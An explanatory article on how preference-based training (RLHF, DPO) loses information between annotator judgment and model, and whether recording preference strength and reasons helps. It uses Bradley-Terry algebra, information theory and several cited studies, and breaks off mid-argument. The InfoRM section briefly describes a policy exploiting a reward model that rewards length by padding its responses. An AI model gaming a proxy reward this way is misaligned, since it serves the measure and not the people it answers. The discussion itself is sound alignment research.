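# Information Loss in Preference-Based Training, and Whether Preference Strength and Reasons Can Restore It

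## The stages of preference training and what each leaves out

Preference-based training methods adjust a language model so that its answers come closer to what people want. A developer shows people pairs of model responses, records which response they prefer in each pair, and uses these choices to train the model. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert sees RLHF as the method for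 qualities that are hard to quantify, such as style.

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an RLHF dataset typically contains a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that the annotator preferred. Critics of recording so little want annotators to also record preference strength, which is how much better they think the preferred response is, and the reason for their preference, as free text or as a tag from a list. Whether either addition would help depends on where in the process the information is lost.

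### From judgment to label

Suppose an annotator makes two comparisons. In the first, a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. One response warns that combining the drugs can cause serious bleeding and tells the user to ask a pharmacist for an alternative. The other recommends the usual dose. The annotator strongly prefers the warning because the other answer could put someone in hospital. In the second, a user wants an invitation to a birthday party. Both drafts give the correct date and address, and the annotator slightly prefers one for its opening line.

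The annotator judges the prompt and the two responses using whatever they know and care about, and forms a preference with a direction, a strength, one or more grounds and some degree of confidence. This step already loses information, since people read quickly and do not consult all their values before they prefer one text to another. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, models the annotator as two communication channels in a row, each with limited capacity. The first carries a person's values into an internal judgment, and the second carries that judgment into an observable signal. Cao regards the first channel as the usual bottleneck. If that is right, a more detailed form can recover only some of the lost information, because much of the loss happens before the annotator starts filling it in.

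Some annotations may also contain little preference information to lose. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotations range from stable preferences, through weak ones that the situation partly creates, to answers with no preference behind them, and that the field has no tools for telling where a given annotation falls. The drug comparison clearly reflects a stable preference, but the invitation choice might not, since the same annotator could well choose the other draft tomorrow.

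The next stage turns the judgment into a label. The simplest form offers two buttons and produces a two-way label, which records only which response won. Other forms produce a graded label, which adds an ordered level of strength. Lambert shows a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one response, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other, and an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic that does not allow ties. With two buttons, the annotator's two comparisons yield records of the same form: prompt, winner, loser. These records omit the strength of the preference, the reason for it, and the annotator's confidence. They also omit whether the losing response was acceptable, although the losing invitation was usable and the losing drug advice was dangerous. A form that forces a choice cannot record the selection of several responses, which was the most common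 behaviour across 321 preference events in *Hidden Consensus* (2026), where annotators could select more than one.

### From labels to scores

A developer then pools the labels of many annotators, which in effect reduces them to a proportion for each pair. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, writes this proportion as $P_x(y \succ y')$, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ on prompt $x$, and notes that most methods take nothing else as input. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, when RLHF ignores who gave which label, the training data affect the deployed model's behaviour only through these proportions. Pooling thus drops the annotators' identities and any pattern across one person's labels. The proportions retain some information about preference strength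 because people waver more over close calls, so a 95-to-5 split suggests a wider gap than a 60-to-40 split. A pair judged by only one annotator provides no such information, and nine-in-ten agreement looks the same whether the reasons behind it are trivial or grave.

The reward model turns the pooled comparisons into scores. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer, so that it produces a single number for a prompt and a response. To connect numbers with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model:

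$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference between the two scores is the reward gap. A gap of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 to 73%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. As Lambert points out, only gaps matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes no probability.

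Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, which amounts to minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model, $D$ for the dataset, $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the dataset. Nothing in the formula refers to strength. Suppose that at the start of training the reward model gives equal scores to both responses in each of the annotator's pairs. Both gaps are 0, both pairs have a loss of $-\ln 0.5$, or about 0.69, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is $-0.5$ for both. Training therefore pushes the warning above the bad advice exactly as hard as it pushes one opening line above the other. Once a gap has grown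 to 2, the push falls to about 0.12, again for both. (Some developers have put strength back in by means of a margin, a target for the gap that they set larger for stronger preferences.)

This stage produces one number per response. That number combines accuracy, tone, length and safety, and nobody can tell from it how much each one contributed.

### From scores to the model

The last stage changes the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy and treats as a probability distribution over responses. The scores go in, and new probabilities come out. The standard objective is

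$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a copy from before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. The positive number $\beta$ sets how much a departure from the reference model costs. The penalty has a practical purpose: Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that without it language models often learn to produce nonsensical text.

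This objective has an exact solution, which shows what the reward gaps are for:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The odds of one response over another rise by a factor of $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, so the size of the gap determines how far the policy moves. Missing information about preference strength can therefore do harm. For example, a reward model might learn from the annotator's two choices to add one point for a needed drug warning and one point for a lively style. A dull response with the warning would then score the same as a lively one without it, so the reward would not shift the policy toward either, even though the annotator would readily choose the one with the warning.

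Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. The idea is to solve the last equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$, and to put that expression into the Bradley-Terry model. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses and cancels, which leaves

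$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbols are the same as before, except that $\theta$ now stands for the policy's parameters. DPO removes a stage, but the problem with the two comparisons remains. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so the log-ratios between them are all zero, and both pairs again have a loss of 0.69 and the same weight.

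### Counting the loss in bits

Information theory offers a measure for what goes missing. If a quantity $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

bits. Entropy expresses how uncertain an observer is about $X$ before learning it; a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between $X$ and another quantity $Y$ is the part of that uncertainty which $Y$ removes:

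$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

where $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average entropy that $X$ still has for someone who knows $Y$. If $Y$ settles $X$ completely, the mutual information equals the whole entropy of $X$. If the two have nothing to do with each other, it is zero.

Now let $J$ be the annotator's judgment, $L$ the label and $M$ the trained model, and suppose that the judgment influences the model only through the label. The data-processing inequality then states that

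$$I(J;M) \le I(J;L)$$

No stage after labeling can add information about the annotator's judgment. Better optimizers and larger reward models can only preserve more of the information in the label.

The inequality applies when the context is held fixed, as Cao's version makes explicit. Here the context is the prompt and the two responses. A reward model starts out as a language model that has processed a great deal of text about drugs and bleeding. From the text of the two comparisons alone, it might assign a larger gap to the drug warning than to the opening line, and this would often match what annotators think. The inequality allows this because it concerns only what the annotator's judgment held beyond such a guess. For example, this annotator may have found the second invitation's opening line insulting to one of the guests. Once the judgment is reduced to a two-way label, that knowledge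 is permanently lost.

If a form has six options, on which either response can be slightly better, better or much better, and annotators use all six equally often, a label carries $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits. Recording only which response is better leaves 1 bit, which removes about three fifths of the label's entropy. Real annotators will not use the levels evenly. If 60% of their preferences were slight, 30% middling and 10% strong, the graded label would carry 2.30 bits. A more serious problem is that entropy includes noise as well as signal. An annotator who wavers at random between "slightly better" and "better" increases the label's entropy without increasing its mutual information with the judgment.

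Some of the difference is surely noise of this sort. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, participants compared pairs of responses on a five-point scale, and some judged the same pairs again in a second session. They preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first marked it "much" better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had marked it "slightly" better. If errors are independent and equally likely in both sessions and both directions, these rates imply that a "much" label carries about 0.38 bits about the direction of a person's stable preference, and a "slightly" label about 0.13. The samples are small, so these estimates are rough. They suggest that a two-way label carries much less than its nominal one bit, and that recorded strength, though noisy, helps identify the more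 reliable labels even for someone who only needs to know which response was preferred.

Cao goes further and derives a floor under the error of any method. In the simplest case there are $M$ equally likely things that a person might want, and the feedback carries at most $C$ bits about them. The share of wrong guesses is then at least

$$1 - \frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}$$

With 64 possibilities, the floor is 67% for 1-bit feedback and 40% for 2.58-bit feedback. Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot get below the floor if the feedback's capacity stays fixed. That condition is crucial because capacity increases when ten annotators judge the same pair, or when one annotator adds a grade and a reason. The theorem does not establish which is better value for money.

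### Never asked for, thrown away, or beyond recovery

Losses in this pipeline come about in different ways, and the remedy depends on which it is.

Some information is lost because annotators are never asked for it. The two-button form has no field for an annotator's fear that a patient will bleed, so no change to the training method can recover it. Only a different form could capture it, and that would take more time.

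Developers also pay to collect some information that they then discard. The clearest documented case is in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built its Llama 3 models. Annotators rated each preference as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. To train both the reward model and the DPO policy, Meta used the pairs from the top two levels and discarded pairs with similar responses. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes this as treating the top two levels as the same and discarding the rest. On this reading, the drug comparison would enter training as a plain win, with no record that it was rated above "better", and the invitation would not enter at all.

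If we assume for simplicity that annotators use all levels equally, each comparison Meta collected carries 3 bits, because four levels in two directions make eight possible labels. After the merging and dropping, half of the comparisons supply 1 bit each and half supply none, for an average of 0.5. Meta still used strength to decide which pairs to keep. It also had annotators edit some of the chosen responses, which restored some detail by giving a ranking of three (edited above chosen above rejected). For the previous model, described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had also used the levels as margins in the loss. It dropped that term for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the amount of data grew.

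Liu and colleagues distinguish two losses that such a procedure combines. Leaving out pairs that annotators rate as equal reduces the number of samples, and merging "slightly better" with "better" removes information about the samples that remain. A developer can accept either loss without the other.

Meta's practice is not unusual. Lambert notes that answers on Anthropic's early eight-point scale, like those in other projects, were eventually reduced to a binary signal for the reward model. Ratings are often reduced in the same way. For UltraFeedback, a prominent dataset of AI feedback, Lambert describes a procedure that pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly selected lower-rated one. A pair rated 5 and 4 then gets the same "chosen" and "rejected" labels as a pair rated 5 and 1. Discarding information can be justified. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models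 only on the "much better" pairs because the "slightly better" ones had proved so inconsistent. But where the grades are reliable, this is the easiest lost information to restore, because the developer already has the data and only needs a loss function that uses them.

A third part of the information is in the data but doesn't reach the model, because the data fit more than one explanation. The dataset contains the full text of the drug warning and a label showing that it won. But the warning is also longer and more polite than the bad advice, and it mentions a pharmacist. A reward model that scores length explains this win as well as one that scores safety. Casper and colleagues stress that such ambiguity can persist even with unlimited training data. For groups of people, they cite a proof by Zhao and colleagues that nobody can identify a mixture of different reward functions from two-way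 preferences without additional context. More labels of the same sort may not resolve the ambiguity, but a well-chosen comparison might, such as a long answer without the warning against a short one with it. A stated reason for the preference might also help.

### The general case against compression

Casper and colleagues made the general argument in 2023, listing the tradeoff between richness and efficiency in the available types of feedback as a fundamental limitation of RLHF. In their example of what comparisons leave out, an evaluator always recognizes actions of type A as worth 1. The evaluator sees actions of type B as worth 10 in 40% of cases and overlooks them in the other 60%, counting them as worth 0. B is worth 4 on average and A is worth 1, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those wins would score A about 0.4 higher than B. They conclude that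 comparisons lead to policies with high median performance rather than high average performance.

Their survey also describes the drawbacks of richer feedback, however. Numerical scores are more expressive than comparisons, but people calibrate them poorly, differ more in how they use them, and find them harder to give. Language can convey far more in a single evaluation but is correspondingly hard to capture in a reward model. The survey leaves open whether a developer should favor feedback that conveys more or feedback that is easier to collect and model.

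Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, formalize the same process by treating RLHF as an autoencoder, a system that compresses its input into a compact code and then reconstructs the input from it. Encoding collects human preferences and compresses them into a reward model. Decoding uses the reward model to reconstruct, in the policy, the behaviour that people would prefer. They model an annotator's judgment of a pair as a number equal to the true difference in reward plus noise centred on zero. Rounding that number to its sign gives a two-way label, and they note that their model applies better when the rounding is finer.

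Their main theorem gives conditions under which no information is lost in the long run. If the reward model's uncertainty about every reward gap shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, and the policy stage optimizes reward plus a correctly weighted bonus for variety, then the reward gaps converge to the human ones and the policy converges to the ideal human distribution. The dispute is about whether these conditions hold, especially the assumption that a single reward function underlies the judgments, and about how much is lost with the limited data a developer can afford.

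*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that improve models through verbal feedback and arranges the training methods along a "compression spectrum". At one end, the model trains on complete critiques and the revised answers. The next group of methods uses a verbal judgment only to decide which of the model's own outputs to keep as training examples. Process supervision comes after that. Annotators assess each step of the model's reasoning, and training keeps their scores but not their words. Preference training, including RLHF and DPO, is at the far end. The paper calls it the "maximal compression" because it reduces a comparison to a single scalar.

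The spectrum sorts methods by how much language they retain, which is not quite the same as how much they retain about what people want. A long critique may be wrong or irrelevant, and Tayal and colleagues warn in their survey that a model trained on full critiques may learn to follow incorrect ones too. They do not claim to have measured the difference, but suggest that rate-distortion theory, which studies how far a message can be compressed for a given loss of accuracy, might offer a way to do so in future. They also accept the main argument for retaining less language, which is that scale increasingly justifies the loss of detail now that language models can generate preference judgments in bulk.

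### Compression that a developer wants

A good reward model should lose some information, because response texts contain many details that have no bearing on which one people prefer. If the preferred responses in a dataset happen to be longer, a reward model can learn to reward length, and a policy that optimizes its scores will then pad its responses.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model that discards such detail on purpose. Between the text and the score they inserted a narrow internal representation and trained it on the objective

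$$\max_\theta\; I(S;Y) - \gamma\, I(X;S\mid Y)$$

where $X$ is the text of the responses, $S$ the internal representation, $Y$ the human ranking, and $\gamma$ a weight that balances the two terms. Training rewards the representation for predicting the ranking and penalizes it for anything else that it retains about the text. In a simulation, a large reward model played the part of the human annotators and ranked the responses, and the researchers then deliberately reversed 25% of its labels in one version of the data. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's measured score kept rising late in training while its score from the simulated human fell, and the reversed labels made this markedly worse. With InfoRM both scores continued to rise, with or without the noise. The simulated human was itself a model that gives each response one number, so the experiment could not reveal whether the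 method also discards things that matter to people and do not fit into one number. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) carries the approach forward with an objective of the same form.

InfoRM is a good argument against the claim that more information is always better, but a weaker one against asking annotators to record preference strength and reasons. It compresses the text of the responses and leaves the human ranking unchanged. Its first term is meant to preserve as much information about that ranking as possible. Under the same principle, $Y$ could be a graded label or a label with a reason attached.

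There is also evidence that the filter removes too much. *Compression at a Cost* (Liu and Shukla, ICML 2026) examined reward models of this type trained on preference data about safety, comparing the features detectable just before and just after the bottleneck at several strengths of compression. The spurious features disappeared entirely, but the safety-relevant ones also grew weaker. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, ordinary models had a higher average score than the best compressed one. Liu and Shukla call this result an "alignment tax". One possible explanation, which their abstract does not test, is that the bottleneck keeps a feature to the extent that it helps predict which response won. Because every win counts equally, the objective gives a drug warning no priority over a lively opening line, and warnings are more likely to be lost if they decide fewer comparisons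 than style does.

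## The case for simple two-way choices

Defenders of the two-way label accept that each label carries little information. They argue that people make two-way choices more reliably than finer judgments, and that a reward model can recover preference strength by combining many labels. Some also argue that the goal of preference training does not depend on preference strength.

### The early choice of comparisons over scores

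In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between two short video clips. Contractors needed three to five seconds per choice, and after about 700 choices the robots performed nearly as well as versions trained on the true reward. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices made in less than an hour.

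The team asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. To see how the format affected training, they also replaced the human with a program that had access to the true reward. In one version, the program reported only which clip had earned more reward. In another, it gave the exact total for each clip, which the reward model learned to predict.

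On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better than exact scores. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the rewards varied so much in scale that the scores were hard to fit. On Atari, where they had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither format was consistently better. The robotics result shows that a reward model can learn more from less detailed labels when the extra detail is hard to fit. It isn't evidence about human reliability, because the program made no errors.

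*Optimizing with comparisons*, an Arbital post from Christiano's blog on AI control, explains why scoring feels hard. A rater who sees only one response has to guess what else the system could have produced. The scores must also reflect small improvements while always giving the same quality the same number, and these demands conflict. In a comparison, the second response gives the rater a reference point.

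### Noise and time in seven tasks

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested human reliability directly in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and recruited 100 workers for each. Six tasks asked for estimates or ratings of things such as the ages of people in photographs or the pitch of piano notes, and one asked workers to count spelling mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned each worker either to give a number for every item or to say which of two items had the larger value.

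To make the two versions comparable, the researchers converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items a worker had scored higher. A tie counted as half an error. For the five tasks with true answers, the error is the share of wrong comparisons. For the taglines and search results, which had no true answers, it is the share of answers on which workers disagreed. The table gives the revised figures from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), published a year later.

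| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
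| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks and took less time in all seven. The exception was evaluating taglines for originality, clarity and relevance, which is the task most like judging a chatbot's responses. Disagreement about taglines may reflect real differences in taste, which neither format would remove.

The times are for a whole task, not for one answer. The comparison version presented the same questions in pairs, so workers who compared gave half as many answers if each item appeared only once. In that case, an answer took about the same time in both formats for most tasks, but each tagline comparison took nearly 50% longer. Comparing would still be quicker for a given set of items.

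In these results, the comparisons workers made directly were usually more accurate than the ones computed from scores. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two items by scoring both in their heads and subtracting. This also answers an objection, based on the data-processing inequality, that comparisons can never be more informative than scores because anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher. The objection holds only if people compare by scoring both items first.

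### When comparisons give better estimates

A comparison could be less noisy than a score but still less useful, because it provides at most one bit of information. Shah and colleagues therefore asked which format gives better estimates from many combined answers.

Suppose that $d$ items have true values $w_1,\dots,w_d$, all between $-B$ and $B$. A score for item $j$ is $w_j$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison of items $j$ and $k$ reveals only whether $w_j - w_k$ plus noise is positive, where this noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. The researcher collects $n$ answers and spreads them evenly. The minimax error is the average squared error of the best possible estimation method, in the worst case that the assumptions allow. Per item, it is

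$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for scores,}\qquad\text{and between}\quad b_\ell\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}\ \text{ and }\ b_u\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for comparisons.}$$

The constants $b_\ell$ and $b_u$ depend on $B$ and $\sigma$ but not on the number of items or answers. Both errors therefore shrink at the same rate as answers accumulate, and the choice of format comes down to noise:

- Comparisons are better if $b_u\sigma^2 < \sigma_c^2$.
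- Scores are better if $b_\ell\sigma^2 > \sigma_c^2$.
- Between these two conditions, the result does not settle the matter.

The undecided zone is very wide. With the constants in the 2014 paper, comparisons are guaranteed to do better only if the noise variance of scores is at least 80 times that of comparisons, even when the items barely differ in value. If $B$ equals $\sigma$, the figure is about 10,000. The true threshold is probably much lower, but Shah and colleagues left finding it to future work. Their result shows that any disadvantage of one-bit answers does not grow with the size of the dataset, but it gives little practical guidance on which format to choose.

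In the experiments, the researchers repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the items' values from their answers, after fixing the overall scale. For distances between cities, the average squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had been almost equally noisy, it was 0.358 and 0.350. Squared error measures how far off the estimated values are, so comparisons recovered sizes as well as order, and did so more accurately than scores in two of the three tasks.

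Scores can also be biased, and collecting more of them does not remove the bias. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) compares learning from ratings with learning from preferences in a simple decision problem, and finds that preferences give the better guarantee when the bias in human ratings is extreme. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) summarizes the result, the rating-based method keeps a constant performance gap under certain assumptions. The advantage of preferences disappears if bias and uncertainty are equally strong in both formats, so the argument for comparisons depends on people being better at comparing than at scoring.

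### Recovering strength from frequencies

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a developer can infer strength from how often people agree. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, solving the model for the reward gap gives

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Agreement of 75% implies a gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, and agreement of 90% implies a gap of $\ln 9$, or about 2.20. The second preference is therefore twice as strong as the first, although no annotator rated the strength of either. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

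The method works less well for strong preferences. A gap of 4.60 corresponds to 99% agreement, so ten annotators would be unanimous about 90% of the time. With a gap of 2.20, they would still be unanimous about 35% of the time. A unanimous vote of ten therefore does little to distinguish a strong preference from one twice as strong, and the formula assigns an infinite gap to any unanimous vote. The constant in Shah and colleagues' bound grows with the range of values for the same reason.

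Careless errors make it harder to infer the strength of a preference from how often people agree, because the developer has to guess the error rate. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. Under that assumption, average agreement can't exceed 95%, and 90% agreement implies a gap of about 2.83 between the two options, compared with 2.20 if nobody answered at random.

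A developer can measure a large gap without relying on rare dissenting votes by chaining closer comparisons, because gaps add up under Bradley-Terry. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives the example of a response A that beats B 60% of the time, while B beats C 70% of the time. Under the model, A then beats C about 78% of the time. Four steps of 75% agreement add up to a gap of 4.39, which corresponds to almost 99% agreement in a direct comparison. This method requires suitable intermediate responses, and it works only if the gaps really do add up.

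### When each pair has only one label

Preference datasets often contain only one label per pair, so preference strength can't be estimated from how often people chose each text in that pair. The defence of two-way choices is that the reward model combines information from similar pairs. It uses the same parameters for every text, so what it learns from one pair affects its scores for others.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs of otherwise equally good responses in which only one response includes a needed drug warning, and the response with the warning wins 900 times. In another 1,000 pairs, the only difference is a livelier opening line, which wins 600 times. One annotator judges each pair. During training, each win widens the gap between the two scores and each loss narrows it, until the predicted chance of winning matches the observed rate. This happens at a gap of 2.20 for the warning,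 which wins 90% of the time, and 0.41 for the opening line, which wins 60% of the time. The reward model therefore adds more than five times as much to the score for the warning as for the opening line, even though no pair was judged twice and no one recorded how strong each preference was.

For this to work, the pairs that the model treats as alike must really be alike. If half of the warnings were vital and won 99% of the time, while the other half were routine and won 81% of the time, the total would still be 900 wins. A reward model that could not tell them apart would give both a gap of 2.20, when the correct gaps are 4.60 for the vital warnings and 1.45 for the routine ones. A model flexible enough to memorize each pair separately can also fail, because it can keep widening the gap in favour of whichever response won when that pair has no opposing result to limit it.

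Pooling also treats every kind of disagreement the same way. A 75% win rate can arise because every annotator picks the response three times out of four, or because three quarters of them always pick it and the rest never do. The reward model learns a reward gap of 1.10 in both cases, but in the second case this number does not describe how strong anyone's preference is.

### Win rate as the goal

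A different defence does without recovering strength. Zhang and Ranganath ask how anyone could evaluate a language model using only a distribution of two-way preferences, and set two conditions:

- **Respect for preferences.** For one prompt, one response and one opposing response, the evaluation must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's response.
- **Respect for prevalence.** The evaluation must weight each case by how often it occurs. If a model behaves like one system 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time, for example, its evaluation is the corresponding weighted average. The same applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

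They prove that an evaluation meets both conditions if and only if it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the opponent and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate, the share of comparisons that the policy wins. On this view, two-way labels are enough, because they are samples from the only human quantity in the formula. An annotator's statement that one response is much better would change nothing in it.

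The freedom to choose $h$ weakens the conclusion. Under the Bradley-Terry model, setting $h(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ turns the formula into average reward plus a constant, so the proof does not favour win rate over average reward. The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose drug questions and invitations are equally common, and every model gives one fixed response to each prompt. One model beats the opponent 75% of the time on both kinds of prompt. Another wins 95% of the time on drug questions and 50% on invitations. The first has the higher win rate (75% against 72.5%), but the second has the higher average reward relative to the opponent (1.47 against 1.10). Two-way preferences cannot determine which model is better, because that depends on how much an additional win is worth when agreement is already high.

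Zhang and Ranganath partly answer this by proving that, if Bradley-Terry holds, every choice of $h$ leads to the same optimal policy, which has the highest possible win rate against any opponent. This is because a policy that can always give the best response only needs to know which response that is. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with three versions of $h$ on two datasets, and none was consistently better than the others. Success in optimizing the objective predicted the final win rate better than the choice of $h$ did. However, they measured win rate, which would not reveal an improvement on the few prompts where people care most. The proof also applies to a policy that is free to choose the best response everywhere. Under the usual penalty for leaving the reference model, the size of the reward gaps matters too.

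Christiano's post on comparisons defends discarding preference strength without assuming Bradley-Terry. He treats the comparison as a game in which two players each propose a response and the preferred one wins a point. Training aims for the minimax equilibrium, a mix of responses that no alternative reliably beats. This makes sense even if people's preferences are circular and no set of scores could represent them. For most applications he has in mind, Christiano considers the equilibrium perfectly fine even if the comparisons record only a winner. He is less sure of the general principle, and says the equilibrium may be the only candidate for a sensible solution and still not be sensible.

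### What the view has to deny

Someone who relies on frequencies has to deny that two preferences with the same level of agreement can differ in strength in a way that should affect training. If 95% of annotators prefer the drug warning and 95% prefer the same opening line for an invitation, both preferences get a reward gap of 2.94. Critics object that the frequency of a preference does not measure its importance. The defender must reply either that such cases are rare or that the model should treat the two preferences alike.

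Someone who relies on win rate can admit that the warning matters more, but must deny that training should aim to reflect this. The proof offers little support for that denial, because it defines preference data as two-way labels and shows only what such labels can justify. It would not apply if annotators also recorded preference strength. A critic could even cite the proof as a reason to collect more information, since it shows how little an evaluation can draw from two-way labels alone.

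The evidence on human reliability has the same gap. Christiano and colleagues and Shah and colleagues compared two-way choices with scores for single items, but neither team asked people how much better one item was than another. The five-point form that Lambert describes is still a comparison, so annotators keep the reference point they lack when scoring a response alone. They might choose the better response as accurately as they do in a two-way choice, and also give some usable information about how much better it is.

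Shah and colleagues analysed theoretically the case where people report numerical differences between pairs. With noise of a fixed size, the error of the best estimate stays bounded however far apart the items' values are, whereas with two-way choices it grows without limit. A defender of two-way labels can still reply that people report differences too inconsistently for this to help. That depends on how annotators behave, which can't be settled by the theory.

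## The case for recording how strong a preference is

Supporters of recording preference strength argue that two-way labels leave out information developers need, even if annotators never make a mistake. Training changes a model's answers to many prompts at once, and a change that improves one answer can make another worse. A developer who knows only which response is better on each prompt cannot tell whether the improvement is large enough to justify accepting the change.

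### Identical labels, different models

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, turn this point into an impossibility theorem. They begin with a developer's preferences over whole models. Suppose the developer can rank any two models, ranks them consistently, and meets two standard conditions from decision theory (continuity and independence). Then a sum of this form represents the developer's preferences:

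$$U(\pi)=\sum_x\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the value the developer places on response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training must choose from a feasible set of models that the network can represent and that stay close enough to the pretrained one. According to the theorem, no algorithm that uses only binary comparisons of responses to the same prompt can find the developer's favourite model for every feasible set and every set of preferences.

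The proof needs only two prompts and two models. Suppose training can produce only a careful model, which gives the ibuprofen warning and the duller invitation, or a lively model, which gives the dangerous drug advice and the livelier invitation. Two developers both prefer the warning to the dangerous advice and the livelier invitation to the duller one. The first developer's users act directly on what they read, so the warning is worth 100 and the livelier invitation 1. The second developer has a pharmacist check every drug answer before users see it, so the warning is worth 0.5 and the livelier invitation 1.

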